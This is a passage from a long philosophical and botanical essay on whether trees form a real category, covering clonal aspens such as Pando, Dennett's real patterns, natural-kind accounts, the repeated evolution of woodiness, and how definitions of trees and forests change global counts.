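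The ratio of trunks to clones varies widely between stands. In *Aging in a Long-Lived Clonal Tree*, Ally, Ritland and Otto (2010) found that 719 aspen trunks at one site belonged to 20 clones, while 152 trunks at another belonged to 29. Converting one count into the other therefore requires DNA testing.

Root systems are harder to count, because somebody has to trace the connections underground. De Byle injected a tracer into trunks in 119 clones of a related aspen and looked for it in other trunks (*Detection of Functional Intraclonal Aspen Root Connections by Tracers and Excavation*). He described the trunks of a clone as joined "to some extent" through the parent roots. According to Friends of Pando's *How Pando Works*, Pando's trunks generally share one root system, but an outlying section can become cut off and still count as part of Pando. If a section has been cut off, Pando has one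 genotype and more than one root system.

One connected root system can also contain two genotypes, because the roots of neighbouring trees that grew from different seeds sometimes fuse. In *The clonal root system of balsam poplar in upland sites of Quebec and Alberta*, Adonsou, DesRochers and colleagues (2016) washed the soil away from three stands to look for such grafts and for parental roots. Gardeners do something similar when they graft a shoot of one apple variety onto the roots of another. People call the result one apple tree, although its shoot and roots descend from different seeds. Every Bramley apple tree, however, carries shoots descended from a single seedling, so a strict count of genets would treat the Bramley parts of trees in different countries as one individual.

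Even the number of genotypes depends on how much genetic difference the geneticist ignores. Cells acquire mutations as a plant grows. *A genome assembly and the somatic genetic and epigenetic mutation rate* describes a wild poplar whose two main stems have been evolving independently for about 330 years. If a tree had to have identical DNA throughout, this poplar would be at least two trees.

It is also unclear what makes a tree the same tree over time. Individual aspen trunks live for about a century on average, but *Mosaic of somatic mutations in one of Earth's largest organisms, Pando*, a preprint, estimates Pando's age at between 12,000 and 37,000 years, though one reviewer thought the data unsuited to dating the clone at all. Utah State University considers it unlikely that any tissue from the original seedling survives. (An old oak, by contrast, keeps dead wood from its early years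 inside its trunk.) Pando can't have remained the same tree by keeping the same cells. Growing out of an earlier stage doesn't seem to be enough to make it the same tree either, because a cutting also grows out of the plant it came from, and a gardener who plants one in another town would normally say she has a new tree.

All these counts support the sceptic's point that the boundaries of a tree depend on scale and purpose. Someone counting the trees a storm blew down counts trunks, while someone studying inheritance counts genotypes. But they don't disagree about the category. Whether Pando is one tree or 47,000, it consists of aspen, and both people would call aspens trees.

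### Particles arranged treewise

Some philosophers avoid the question of how many trees there are by denying that there are any. In their view, only particles exist, some of them arranged treewise, meaning in the way that leads people to say there is a tree. One argument is that the particles already do everything the tree is supposed to do. If an oak falls on a shed, the particles acting together are enough to crush the shed, so the oak seems to add nothing.

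Peter van Inwagen, who defended a well-known version of the view in *Material Beings* (1990), makes an exception for living organisms. He holds that particles make up a larger object only when their activity constitutes a life, so oaks exist but tables don't. A dead log is only particles arranged logwise, which is a stranger conclusion than either side reached when Steiner and Wentworth argued about logs. Van Inwagen accepts that it can be vague whether a particle is caught up in a life, so he doesn't need an exact edge for the oak. But we can't use his view to count Pando without first knowing whether its trunks share one life or have many.

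Defenders of ordinary objects reply that particles arranged treewise are all it takes for a tree to exist. Someone who says there is an oak by the gate isn't claiming to have found an ingredient besides the particles. This reply seems right about what people ordinarily mean, although it won't persuade someone who thinks an object has to do something its particles don't. But denying that trees exist wouldn't settle much about the word. If it is doubtful whether a 4 m hawthorn is a tree, it is equally doubtful whether its particles are arranged treewise, and we would still want to know what such arrangements have in common.

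### Patterns that shorten a description

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, counts a pattern as real if some description that uses it is shorter than a full list of the data. This test applies to arrangements as well as to objects. Dennett was mainly interested in whether beliefs exist, but he started with a grid of 900 black and white dots. Each of its ten rows alternates ten black dots with ten white, starting with black, which makes five black bars. A list of the dots takes 900 bits, one for each dot, while a rule for printing the bars is much shorter. If a few dots are wrong, the rule plus a list of the exceptions is still shorter than the full list.

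Suppose, for illustration, that the rule takes 50 bits and that it takes 10 bits to say where each wrong dot is. With nine wrong dots, the description takes 50 + 90 = 140 bits. With 225 wrong dots, a quarter of the grid, it takes 2,300 bits, which is much worse than the list. But a code designed for that rate of error can specify all the exceptions in about

900 × (−0.25 log₂ 0.25 − 0.75 log₂ 0.75) ≈ 730 bits.

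Adding the rule brings the total to 780 bits, so the bars are still a real pattern. When half the dots are wrong, the exceptions alone take 900 bits, and the bars are no longer a real pattern.

An oak easily passes this test. A list of every cell's position would be immensely long, but someone who knows that the cells belong to an oak can shorten it a great deal, because the branches join the trunk, the leaves have much the same shape, and the oak will be in the same place tomorrow. She can treat the few doubtful cells at the surface as exceptions, or ignore them, so she doesn't need to solve the problem of the many first.

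The test also allows a pattern to outlast its materials. Dennett's example is the Game of Life, in which a simple rule switches the cells of a grid on and off. A group of five lit cells called a glider appears to travel across the grid, although no cell ever moves. We can predict what will happen much more easily by following the glider than by calculating every cell. Like the glider, Pando keeps a recognisable form while new trunks replace old ones.

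It is less clear whether this makes existence depend on the describer. Dennett says that a pattern is real "whether or not anyone can concoct" the shorter description. Creatures with other senses might notice patterns that people miss, and those patterns would have been there all along. So an oak would still be a real pattern if everyone who could recognise it died.

But the length of a description depends on the language. Someone could invent a language that describes a particular grid of random dots with a single letter. Dennett answers that names have to belong to a general system, and a system with a name for every possible grid would need names as long as the list. But a language could still give one grid a short description and make the descriptions of the others only slightly longer. A theorem about description length limits this problem by showing that, for any two general-purpose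 programming languages, the shortest descriptions of the same data differ by no more than a fixed amount, which depends on the length of a program that translates between them. That amount could be larger than the whole saving for 900 dots, but the saving for all the cells of an oak would be far larger than any translator of reasonable length. The choice of language might therefore determine whether a faint pattern in a small data set is real, but it is unlikely to matter for oaks.

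The test may also admit too many patterns. McAllister points out that data exhibit many patterns, and asks how we can tell which are evidence of something in the world. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes a stricter test, based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having the pattern.

Dennett accepts that two people can find different patterns in the same data, and that both patterns can be real. One person might use a simple pattern and tolerate many errors, while the other uses a complicated pattern and makes fewer. If both can make money by betting on their predictions, there may be no deeper fact about which one is right, and the choice between the patterns is up to the observer.

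Pando seems to be a case of this kind. The trunk is the better unit for predicting what a storm will knock over. The clone is better for predicting what a trunk will look like, since DeWoody and colleagues found that its genetic boundary matched one botanists had already drawn from the appearance of the trees. An observer can choose between these units according to what she wants to predict. But if she drew a boundary that included the neighbouring clones and left out half of Pando, she would predict the appearance of the trunks less well, whatever her reasons for drawing it.

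## Natural kinds: what trees have in common

The members of a natural kind must resemble one another for some shared reason. We can describe an oak briefly because its parts are so closely related, but this doesn't show that oaks, pines and palms have anything important in common. Whether trees meet this requirement depends partly on how plants build trunks and on how often they have gained or lost the ability to do so.

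### How plants build a trunk

All plants lengthen their shoots and roots through primary growth, in which small groups of cells at the tips keep dividing. Most trees also have secondary growth, which thickens the stem. A thin cylinder of dividing cells, the vascular cambium, runs up the stem beneath the bark. The cells it produces on its inner side become xylem, which carries water up from the roots, and those on its outer side become phloem, which carries sugars. Wood is the xylem that builds up this way. Its cell walls contain a lot of lignin, a stiff material, and most of its cells die but stay in place. Each new layer surrounds the older ones, so the trunk grows wider and stronger.

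Oaks and pines both grow like this, but palms don't. Neupane, Zanne and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling trait heterogeneity and inferring causal links in the macroevolution*, point out that palms have no vascular cambium and never produce wood. A young palm widens its stem close to the ground before growing upwards, so its trunk has nearly its full width from the start. Stiff fibres around the strands of water-carrying tissue hold it up. Tree ferns don't make wood either. Hard tissue stiffens their stems, and a thick coat of roots growing down the outside adds support. The dragon tree of the Canary Islands, a relative of asparagus, does thicken its trunk, but with a different layer of dividing cells, which adds whole new strands of tissue.

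Whether a palm is woody therefore depends on the definition. An anatomist can require wood made by a vascular cambium, which excludes palms. Neupane and colleagues use a functional definition, requiring only an above-ground stem that persists as conditions change, so they count palms as woody. Bananas aren't woody under either definition. One of eukaryote's readers pointed out that banana plants can reach 40 feet, but their stems aren't woody and die back after fruiting.

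Having wood doesn't make a plant a tree. *Data from how much of the world is woody* (2025) estimates that 45% to 48% of vascular plants, the plants with water-carrying tissue, are woody, and these include shrubs and lianas. Many plants that botanists class as herbs also make a little wood at the base of the stem.

### How often plants have become woody

eukaryote's example of the maple, the mulberry, the nettle and the strawberry holds up against the botanists' family tree. Mulberries, nettles and strawberries all belong to one order, and maples to another. The latest common ancestor of nettles and strawberries was therefore an ancestor of mulberries too. This allows a third possibility besides eukaryote's two. The older ancestor that mulberries share with maples could have been a tree and this later one a herb, with the mulberry's line becoming trees again afterwards. This would still mean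 that the tree form evolved more than once.

Reversals of this kind are common, at least for wood. Botanists generally think that the first flowering plants were woody, that many of their descendants became herbs, and that some of those herbs later became woody again. This has often happened on islands, where it is called insular woodiness. eukaryote wrote that wood had evolved independently at least 38 times among the native plants of the Canary Islands. *Insular woodiness on the Canary Islands* (Lens, Davin and colleagues, 2013) gives the same figure, and counts 220 insular woody species in 34 genera. Later in 2021, *Temporal and palaeoclimatic context of the evolution of insular woodiness* (Hooft van Huysduynen, Janssens and colleagues) used newer family trees to revise the counts to 196 species and at least 35 shifts. Some plants may have become woody on neighbouring islands instead,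 and counting them all could raise the number of shifts to 43.

*The evolution of insular woodiness* (Zizka, Onstein and colleagues, 2022) identified 1,097 insular woody species worldwide and at least 175 shifts to woodiness on 31 archipelagos. A preprint, *Global convergence in wood evolution is driven by drought on continents*, adds 513 shifts on continents.

These are origins of wood, however, not of trees. Hooft van Huysduynen and colleagues describe the island lineages as mostly small shrubs. A few became treelike. According to *Parallel evolution of arborescent carrots (Daucus) in Macaronesia*, relatives of the carrot became small trees separately in Cape Verde, within the last 130,000 years, and in a lineage from the Canaries and Madeira. Yet these trees have the same wood anatomy as their low-growing relatives.

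The counts also depend on how botanists reconstruct ancestors. In early studies, they chose the history with the fewest changes. Neupane and colleagues instead let some lineages change faster than others and allowed several changes along a single branch. They studied the eudicots, which make up about three quarters of flowering plants. Of 10,225 woody species, only 972 had a high probability of having been woody throughout their history. They conclude that the family tree alone can't show whether all the others had herbaceous ancestors. They prefer a model in which woodiness is a continuous hidden quantity, and a plant counts as woody once it passes a threshold. Lineages switch back and forth often near the threshold and rarely far from it.

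The genetic evidence helps explain why switching is so easy. In 2008 Siegbert Melzer and colleagues disabled two genes that control flowering in thale cress, a small annual herb, and the plants grew woody stems. Neupane and colleagues cite this experiment and a 2022 study in which making another gene more active delayed reproduction and had a similar effect. eukaryote inferred that there are no special tree genes, and that a herb already has the genes it needs to make wood. The experiments support the claim about wood, but neither turned thale cress into a tree, as eukaryote acknowledged.

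### Four accounts of natural kinds

Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued in the 1970s that the members of a natural kind share a hidden nature that scientists can discover and that explains how the members look and behave. Gold is the element with atomic number 79, so a yellow metal with a different atomic number isn't gold, however much it looks like gold. Trees don't seem to share a nature of this sort. They don't form a lineage separate from other plants, and they don't all have wood, since palms have none. Genes are no more promising. eukaryote quotes Andrew Groover, who thought it would be folly to look for genes that poplars have and thale cress lacks.

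Putnam thought that if samples of water had turned out to share no important inner structure, anything with enough of water's superficial features would have been water. "Tree" could work the same way, but trees would still not be a kind like gold.

Biological species seem to fail this test too. English oaks vary genetically, and a mutant seedling that lacked some stretch of DNA found in all the others would still be an English oak. If English oaks aren't a natural kind, we learn little about trees by finding that they aren't one either. A defender of the test can reply that the essence of a species is its ancestry, so any plant descended from the right population is an English oak. By that standard, English oaks would be a natural kind but trees would not.

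Richard Boyd proposed an account that suits biology better, in which a natural kind is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. No single property is essential, so the account allows for trees without wood. Trees clearly have such a cluster, which includes height, a thick self-supporting stem and a long life. Neupane and colleagues found that woodiness, height and the width of the water-carrying vessels are correlated across the eudicots, even after allowing for shared ancestry.

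Two good candidates for the mechanism are the vascular cambium and competition for light. The cambium adds wood inside each plant every year, which strengthens the stem and replaces water channels damaged by frost or drought. This helps the plant to become both tall and old. Competition affects lineages because a plant that outgrows its neighbours shades them, so over many generations natural selection can favour height, along with the strong stem and long life that height requires.

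Carl Craver argued against Boyd in 2009 that people's interests help decide whether two mechanisms count as the same, because the answer depends on how finely we describe them. A botanist who defined trees by the cambium would exclude palms and have to include many shrubs. One who defined them by competition for light would include palms, but would also have to include lianas, which compete for light by climbing other plants. Neither choice gives the ordinary category, and the choice partly decides what a tree is. Boyd's defenders can answer that a kind may depend on several mechanisms at once. Oaks and pines would then be at the centre of the cluster because both mechanisms apply to them, and palms would be further out.

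Dupré's account allows many cross-cutting groupings and has a much weaker requirement. Trees need only share some real features that matter to a legitimate inquiry, such as one in ecology. In *Volcanic deposits select for woodiness on islands*, for example, Biedermann, Lens and colleagues tested the idea that volcanic ash favours woody plants of any ancestry because it buries the shorter herbs. They surveyed 123 plots on five ash fields on La Palma, aged between 54 and 6,000 years, and woody species dominated all five fields.

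If ash does favour woody plants, an ecologist has good reason to group them together whatever their ancestry. But the evidence is weaker than the title suggests, because the share of woody plants didn't fall farther from the crater, where the ash is thinner. Ancestry also mattered. Species that had become woody on islands were most common on the three youngest fields, while those descended from woody colonists were more common on older ground. An ecologist on La Palma would therefore want to classify the plants by both growth form and descent, as Dupré would expect.

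Trees pass Dupré's test easily, but almost any grouping might pass it too. Even the pointless word for woody plants between 7 and 9 m tall picks out plants that share a range of heights, and a gardener planting beneath power lines might find it useful. Dupré could still call a grouping arbitrary for one inquiry and not for another. The MIT Press Reader's *Are Whales Fish?* calls "whale" a biologically arbitrary category because it leaves out dolphins, which are more closely related to the toothed whales than the baleen whales are. "Tree" is arbitrary in the same way for someone studying descent. But showing that trees are real for some purpose doesn't explain much about how the category differs from the gardener's.

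In *On Clear and Confused Ideas* (2000), Ruth Millikan describes a real kind as one about which we can learn a good deal from a few members, because there is a reason why the others are similar. Samples of a chemical element are alike because they share an inner structure. Oaks are alike through a kind of copying, since each inherits its features from earlier oaks. Someone who examines one English oak can predict the leaves, flowers, acorns and wood of another. From the same oak she can predict that a pine's trunk will thicken with age, but not that the pine will have acorns, and even the prediction about the trunk mostly fails for a palm.

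Trees are therefore a much poorer real kind than oaks, and copying doesn't explain why an oak resembles a palm. Millikan mentions other reasons members of a kind may be alike, including a common function and a common environment. Trees have both to some extent, since their trunks hold leaves up to the light and many grow in the shade of other trees. But Millikan doesn't say how many successful predictions a real kind needs, so we can use her account to rank oaks above trees, and trees above plants of 7 to 9 m, but not to decide where in that ranking the real kinds stop.

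### Descent and convergence

Davis had another reason for objecting when eukaryote called our categories a little arbitrary. He argued that plants are alike in some respects because of common descent and in other respects because of convergent evolution, in which separate lineages come to resemble each other.

The cucumber tree of Socotra shows what he meant. According to one of eukaryote's readers, it is the only member of the cucumber family that grows as a tree. If we compare plants only by measurements of their leaves and flowers, the closest to the cucumber tree are other members of its family. If we compare them only by height, stem thickness and lifespan, the closest are other trees. Both clusters can be real, even though they group the same plants differently.

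Davis made the same point about animals when Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued half-jokingly that dolphins are fish. Davis agreed in *Reply to Nate Soares on Dolphins* (2021) that it would be reasonable to have a word for all swimming creatures, just as we have "tree" for "a convergently evolved strategy". eukaryote had also called a tree a strategy, so they disagreed more about how to describe the lesson than about trees.

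In *Blood Is Thicker Than Water* (2021), Davis argued that common descent is the more informative of the two sources of similarity. It makes organisms alike in far more respects, because the genome influences all their other features. He was confident that nearly all dolphins of one species have the same number of bones, although he couldn't find out what the number was. Living in water gives dolphins a fishlike shape but not gills. Likewise, knowing that a plant belongs to the cucumber family tells us about its flowers, fruit and seeds, while knowing that it is a tree tells us mainly about its size, stem and lifespan.

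How much we can infer about an organism from its ancestry depends on how evolution happens to have gone. One commenter imagined that after another billion years in the sea, whales might resemble fish in 99% of ways. We could then infer very little about them from their descent from land mammals.

The argument about dimensions is also too weak to defend trees as a natural kind, because almost any group forms a cluster along some dimension. Plants between 7 and 9 m tall, for example, cluster along height. It matters more whether one feature of the group lets us predict others. The correlations that Neupane and colleagues found suggest that this is true of woody plants, since knowing that a eudicot is woody helps predict its height and vessel width. Knowing that a plant is 7 to 9 m tall doesn't seem to help us predict its other features any more than knowing that it falls in some other range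 of heights.

Repeated evolution counts against the view that trees share a common descent, and it makes a hidden essence less likely. But Davis suggested that it also makes the category less arbitrary. If all trees had inherited their form from one ancestor, the combination of height, strong stem and long life might have been an accident that its descendants kept. When separate lineages arrive at the same combination, something other than inheritance has to explain it.

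How much this argument proves depends on how separate the lineages were. Another of eukaryote's readers suggested that the Canary Island plants had re-evolved wood by switching on machinery inherited from woody ancestors. The experiments on thale cress make this plausible. If so, the 35 or more shifts show that island conditions repeatedly favoured wood, but not that wood evolved from scratch 35 times. Woody flowering plants share this machinery by descent, so they have more in common than the number of shifts suggests.

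It is also unclear whether the island plants became woody for the same reason that trees are tall. To compare explanations, Zizka and colleagues tested which factors best predict the number of insular woody species. On oceanic islands, the best predictor was a mild climate without strong seasons, followed by drought and by isolation, which they used as a rough measure of competition. In the later preprint, aridity was the best predictor on continents. Wood can protect a plant's water supply in a drought whether or not the plant is tall. The hundreds of shifts to woodiness are therefore weak evidence that one pressure keeps producing trees.

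Palms and tree ferns are better evidence, though fewer in number, because they reach a similar form without a vascular cambium. Extinct relatives of clubmosses and horsetails also grew to the size of trees. ArbNet quotes the botanist Frederic Lens, who dates the first woody trees to about 400 million years ago, long before the oldest known flowering plants. Neither chance nor inheritance from a single ancestor easily explains all these cases. Any plant that holds its leaves high above its neighbours without leaning on them needs a tall, stiff stem that can carry water, and enough time to grow one.

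This gives trees a common function and several features that follow from it, which is more than the plants between 7 and 9 m tall have in common but much less than oaks do. Someone who knows only that a plant is a tree can't tell whether its trunk contains annual rings, or whether cutting off its top will kill it, as it does most single-trunked palms.

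## Purpose: how different users define a tree

People who list, count or protect trees need a rule for whether a 4 m plant is one. Botanic Gardens Conservation International (BGCI) lists the world's tree species so that conservationists can assess the threats to each one. Its *GlobalTreeSearch* (2017) defines a tree as a woody plant that usually has a single stem and grows at least 2 m tall. A plant with several stems qualifies if at least one upright stem is 5 cm thick at breast height, about 1.3 m above the ground. BGCI includes species that grow as bushes in some places if they naturally grow as trees somewhere in their native range.

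The Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO) sets no minimum height for a tree. According to Knowledge4Policy's *Tree* (2024), a European Commission glossary entry, the FAO requires only a woody perennial with a more or less definite crown and a single main stem, or several stems if people have cut the plant back to make it resprout. The FAO does use height to define a forest. Its definition, quoted in *Representation of tree cover in global land cover products*, requires more than 0.5 hectares of land with trees over 5 m tall whose crowns cover more than 10% of the ground, or with trees able to reach those figures where they stand. A felled hillside replanted with knee-high pines can therefore be a forest. Soil Health Benchmarks adds that the FAO excludes land used mainly for farming or towns, so an orchard of 6 m apple trees is not a forest.

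Scientists who count individual trees need a feature they can measure on each one. *Mapping tree density at a global scale* (Crowther, Glick and colleagues, 2015) estimated the number of trees in the world, counting plants with woody stems more than 10 cm thick at breast height. *An Unexpectedly Large Count of Trees in the West African Sahara* (Brandt, Tucker and colleagues, 2020) used satellite images, which don't show trunk thickness. It counted every woody plant with a visible shadow and a crown of more than 3 m², so a broad shrub could be counted as a tree.

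Botanical glossaries also differ. University of Sydney's *Tree* sets a minimum height, while New York Botanical Garden's *Tree* sets a minimum stem thickness. New York Botanical Garden's *Treelet* covers thinner single-stemmed plants more than 2 m tall, and says the line between treelets and unbranched shrubs or trees is sometimes unclear. The entry *tree size (definition of a tree)* in Tree Terms, a guide to British tree-care vocabulary, quotes a 1974 rule by Mitchell about the height a plant can attain, but adds that in principle there is no minimum size and refers the reader to bonsai.

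Suppose a woody species never grows taller than 4 m, and one plant has reached that height with a single stem 7 cm thick, a definite crown of 4 m² and a clear shadow.

| Definition | Requirement | Is the 4 m plant a tree? |
|---|---|---|
| BGCI | at least 2 m tall, if single-stemmed | yes |
| FAO, quoted by Knowledge4Policy | main stem and definite crown | yes |
| New York Botanical Garden | stem at least 5 cm thick | yes |
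| Brandt and colleagues | crown over 3 m² | yes |
| Mitchell, quoted by Tree Terms | can reach 6 m on a single stem | no |
| University of Sydney | over 8 m tall | no |
| Crowther and colleagues | stem over 10 cm thick | no |

Some of this disagreement is only apparent, because BGCI classifies species, whereas Crowther and colleagues classify individual plants at the time of measurement. An oak seedling belongs to a tree species but is too thin to be included in the world count. But BGCI and the University of Sydney do conflict, since a species that never grows taller than 4 m can be a tree species under one definition and not the other.

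### How the rule changes the count

Before 2015, the usual estimate of the number of trees in the world was about 400 billion, based on satellite images and forest area. Researchers who had measured 1,170 plots then estimated that the Amazon basin alone had 390 billion. Crowther and colleagues used 429,775 ground measurements to estimate a global total of 3.04 trillion. The increase seems to come more from these field data than from any change in the definition of a tree.

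The definition still affects the count. Glick, Bettigole and colleagues (2016), in *Spatially-explicit models of global tree density*, explain that the 10 cm rule separates established trees from seedlings and saplings, and that most international inventories use it. The United States national inventory starts at 12.7 cm (five inches). Suppose, for illustration, that the number of stems above a given thickness is inversely proportional to that thickness. The American rule would then lower the count from 3.04 trillion trees to about 2.4 trillion, and the New York Botanical Garden's 5 cm rule would raise it to about 6.1 trillion. Real forests won't follow this pattern exactly. The choice of rule would matter most in forests with many small trees, and Crowther and colleagues note that the densest forests are often young or recovering ones of this kind.

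In the Sahara and Sahel, Brandt and colleagues counted 1,837,565,501 trees across about 1.3 million km². They set the minimum crown size at 3 m² because smaller bushes are hard to tell from tussocks of grass. A crown of that size fills only twelve pixels of their images. The median crown was 12 m², according to Axios' *1.8 billion individual trees found in West Africa's drylands* (2020), so a minimum of 12 m² would have halved the count.

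*Nation-wide mapping of tree-level aboveground carbon stocks in Rwanda* used sharper aerial photographs and set the minimum crown area at 0.25 m², or four pixels, because crowns of that size were still clearly visible. It found about 355 million trees. *Large trees of the Sierra Nevada, California* (2026) set the minimum at 100 m², 400 times larger, and found 6.5 million. It presents this as a count of crowns at least that large, not as a full census.

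A program that counts crowns also needs a rule for where one tree ends and another begins. The program used in Rwanda separates clumps by treating each tree's crown as round. It would probably count a plant with two trunks and joined roots as one tree if the branches formed a single round crown, and as two if they formed two round crowns.

Other recent counts are harder to compare. *Sub-continental-scale carbon stocks of individual trees in African drylands* assessed more than 9.9 billion trees, but over a wider part of Africa than Brandt and colleagues covered. *Building a 'green ledger' for China's 142.6 billion trees* (Guo, 2025) gives a 2020 total for China within 3% of the 139 billion that PBS reported from Crowther and colleagues' map. Guo told Live Science, in *Chinese scientists use laser drones to count the country's trees*, that the true number could be higher. Even an exact match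 wouldn't show that two teams had counted the same plants, because a method that misses small trees can offset a definition that includes more of them.

### How the rule changes the area of forest

Joseph Sexton and his colleagues measured the effect of a definition more directly in *Conservation policy and the measurement of forests* (2016), by applying two cut-offs to one map. They counted more than 800 official definitions of forest that could be applied to satellite data, all based on the percentage of ground under trees. The United Nations climate convention allows any minimum from 10% to 30%. Moving between those two figures changes the world's forest area by 19.3 million km², about 13% of all land. In the tropics alone, the difference amounts to 45.2 billion tonnes of carbon, which they valued at a trillion dollars.

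Earlier satellite estimates had ranged from 32.1 to 41.4 million km². NASA's *A forest by any other name?* reports that most of the disagreement came from places with a moderate number of trees, such as savannahs, shrublands, mountain ridges and the northern edge of the boreal forest. Clouds, shadows and other technical problems explained little of it. According to *Socio-economic factors and management regimes as drivers of tree cover change*, a study of Nepal, the convention also allows a minimum area anywhere from 0.05 to 1 hectare and a minimum height from 2 to 5 m.

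Even when a definition of forest sets a minimum percentage of tree cover, it usually doesn't specify the size of the area over which to measure it, as Magdon and Kleinn (2012) point out in *Uncertainties of forest area estimates caused by the minimum crown cover criterion*. A dense grove of 0.1 hectares in an open field, for example, has 100% cover if we measure only the grove, 20% if we measure the surrounding half hectare, and 5% if we measure two hectares. Under a 10% minimum, the last measurement would make the grove too sparse to be forest.

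Some cut-offs suit a purpose better than others. *Determining a Threshold to Delimit the Amazonian Forests* compared a global map of tree cover with Brazil's forest maps of Mato Grosso state. Cut-offs of 80% and 85% matched the Brazilian maps best, while those between 10% and 50% included too much savannah. For tracking change over time, however, keeping the same cut-off is more important than choosing a particular one, according to the study.

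A low cut-off also has advantages. The World Resources Institute (WRI) notes that the FAO's 10% rule has brought savannahs into conservation schemes, but adds that a dense half-hectare patch could lose up to 90% of its tree cover and still count as forest. A high cut-off would reveal that loss but exclude many scattered trees. *More than one quarter of Africa's tree cover* found that 29% of the continent's tree cover lies outside areas that a leading map classifies as forest.

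National figures also depend on the choice of data. *Inconsistent estimates of forest cover change in China between 2000 and 2013* varied both the data set and the definition, and its estimates of China's forest cover at the start of that period ranged from 11.5% to 23.2%. China's national inventory gave 18.2%.

According to NASA, Sexton's team wanted either a single global definition of forest or a move away from dividing land into forest and non-forest. Maps could show tree cover, canopy height and biomass, and each user could choose a cut-off to suit the task. This would remove the need for an official boundary, but a government that pays landowners to keep their forests would still have to decide whom to pay.

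### What a mistake costs

The two-curve example of plant heights shows how a purpose can move a boundary. With equal numbers of trees and shrubs, the best cut-off was 4.24 m, where a plant is as likely to be a tree as a shrub. Now suppose that calling a shrub a tree is nine times as bad as calling a tree a shrub. A council that fines people for felling trees without a licence might take this view if it would much rather let an offender go than fine someone for cutting down a shrub.

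If *p* is the probability that a plant is a tree, calling it a tree has an expected cost of 9 × (1 − *p*), and calling it a shrub has an expected cost of *p*. The council does better to call it a tree only when *p* is the larger of the two, which means when the odds are above 9 and the probability is above 0.9. Setting the odds to 9 in the earlier formula gives a cut-off of

*h* = 4.24 × e^(ln 9 / 8.32) ≈ 5.5 m.

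With the costs reversed, the odds need only exceed 1/9, and the cut-off falls to

*h* = 4.24 × e^(−ln 9 / 8.32) ≈ 3.3 m.

A conservation officer marking the trees in a field before a builder clears it might prefer this lower figure, because the builder can't put back a tree she missed.

Neither change moves the centres of the two groups, which remain at 1.5 m and 12 m, and the 4 m plant still has a probability of 0.38 of being a tree. The officer calls it a tree and the council doesn't, although they agree on that probability. They disagree only about plants between 3.3 m and 5.5 m, which are about 6% of the total. For every 1,000 trees and 1,000 shrubs, a cut-off of 4.24 m misclassifies about 19 of each, while one of 5.5 m misclassifies about 5 shrubs and 60 trees. The council makes more mistakes with the higher cut-off, but the total cost of its mistakes falls by nearly half.

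(The heath with nine shrubs for every tree also had a cut-off of 5.5 m, because a ninefold difference in numbers has the same effect on the cut-off as a ninefold difference in cost. But the proportions on the heath changed the probability that a 4 m plant was a tree, and the costs don't.)

For trees as the example describes them, the sceptic's premise about purpose is true but fairly harmless, because two users can need different boundaries and still have the same two clusters in mind. Forests seem to be a worse case. UN-REDD, a United Nations programme on deforestation, reports that the FAO's 2025 assessment found 4.14 billion hectares of forest, or 32% of the world's land. The 19.3 million km² between the 10% and 30% cut-offs is nearly half that area. If so much land lies between two reasonable boundaries, a user's purpose decides much more than a few doubtful cases.

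Few of the official cut-offs seem to have been chosen by weighing errors in this way. BGCI's generous rule would make sense if overlooking a threatened tree were worse than assessing a few shrubs. But Crowther and colleagues mostly followed the inventories that supplied their data, and Brandt and colleagues were limited by what a satellite can show. So differences between definitions are weaker evidence of different purposes than they first appear.

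### What Davis and gjm disagreed about

The consequences of misclassifying something can shift a category's boundary within a given space of features. The botanist and the cook in gjm's example of fruit differ over the space itself, because they weight a plant's features differently, which can change which plants cluster together. Much of gjm's argument with Zack Davis was about how much freedom people have in making such choices.

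Davis held that a word is a signal from which a listener draws inferences, and that mathematical laws determine how good those inferences can be. If a gardener hears that her neighbour has planted a tree, she can expect shade some years later. She could infer much less from a word that covered both trees and lettuces. Davis therefore preferred "fuzzy" to "arbitrary" for the doubtful cases, although he admitted, after looking both words up in a dictionary, that common usage did not clearly support his choice.

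gjm answered, as with fruit, that people must choose the data, the measure of similarity and the goal before these laws can favour any boundary. gjm also questioned the grouping procedure that Davis had mentioned, which represents each category by one central point, and saw no reason why a category as varied as trees should have one.

Davis replied that he agreed a measure of distance was needed, and that his essay *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* (2021) had explained this at length. After looking at the essay, gjm withdrew the suggestion that Davis believed in a single best place for every boundary, and listed the points on which they seemed to agree. One was that some boundaries are worse than others for any reasonable purpose, but people with different purposes can rightly draw different ones. Another was that giving several things one name implies that they resemble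 each other, so the name is reasonable only to the extent that they do. gjm also thought they agreed that it is especially honest to choose boundaries that group similar things together or that keep both messages and errors small.

They still disagreed about other goals. As gjm read the essay, Davis treated every goal besides prediction and communication as a way of deceiving other people or oneself. gjm imagined a man legally named George who hates the name and asks people to call him Fred. Calling him Fred might lead others to guess wrongly what is on his birth certificate, but it deceives nobody. Addressing a man by name isn't a way of predicting things about him. gjm added that people usually draw boundaries where others do, or wherever their brains happen to, and that optimising every word would take too much effort.

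The example doesn't transfer neatly to trees, because a man's name isn't a category. A closer case would be a village council that registers a much-loved 4 m hawthorn as a tree so that nobody can fell it without permission. The council isn't trying to predict anything, and the label misleads nobody who has seen the hawthorn. But someone in another county who used the register to estimate timber would get a slightly less accurate answer. So a category drawn for a purpose other than prediction can be honest among people who know that purpose and still mislead people who don't. The FAO publishes its definition of a forest, but someone who reads only that forests cover 32% of the land is unlikely to realise that the figure can include a hillside of knee-high pines.

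On the choice of word, Davis and gjm seem to be describing different stages of the same process. Given the two curves and how bad the council considers each kind of mistake, the cut-off has to be 5.5 m, so that figure isn't arbitrary. But the council could never learn how bad it is to fine the wrong person by measuring more plants.

### Borders and maps

Scott Alexander gave a fuller defence of classifying by purpose in *The Categories Were Made for Man, Not Man for the Categories* (2014), which goes on to apply the idea to gender. He imagines telling King Solomon that a whale isn't a fish. Solomon has one ministry for sea creatures and another for land animals, and he assigns whales to the first because its officials know about boats. He can accept every fact about whale anatomy and still have a good reason to group whales with fish. Alexander compares categories to national borders, which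 may loop around a tomb or a holy site for historical reasons. In his view, a category, like a border, can be wise or foolish but can't be false.

Davis replied in *Where to Draw the Boundaries?* (2019) that people use categories to make inferences, and that some categories support better inferences than others. He accepts that a purpose can determine which features matter. A political map can leave out all mountains, because its users want to know about countries. But if a mapmaker left Mount Everest off a map of mountains because his sister had died climbing it, he would have a reason for the omission, but the map would mislead anyone who used it to find mountains.

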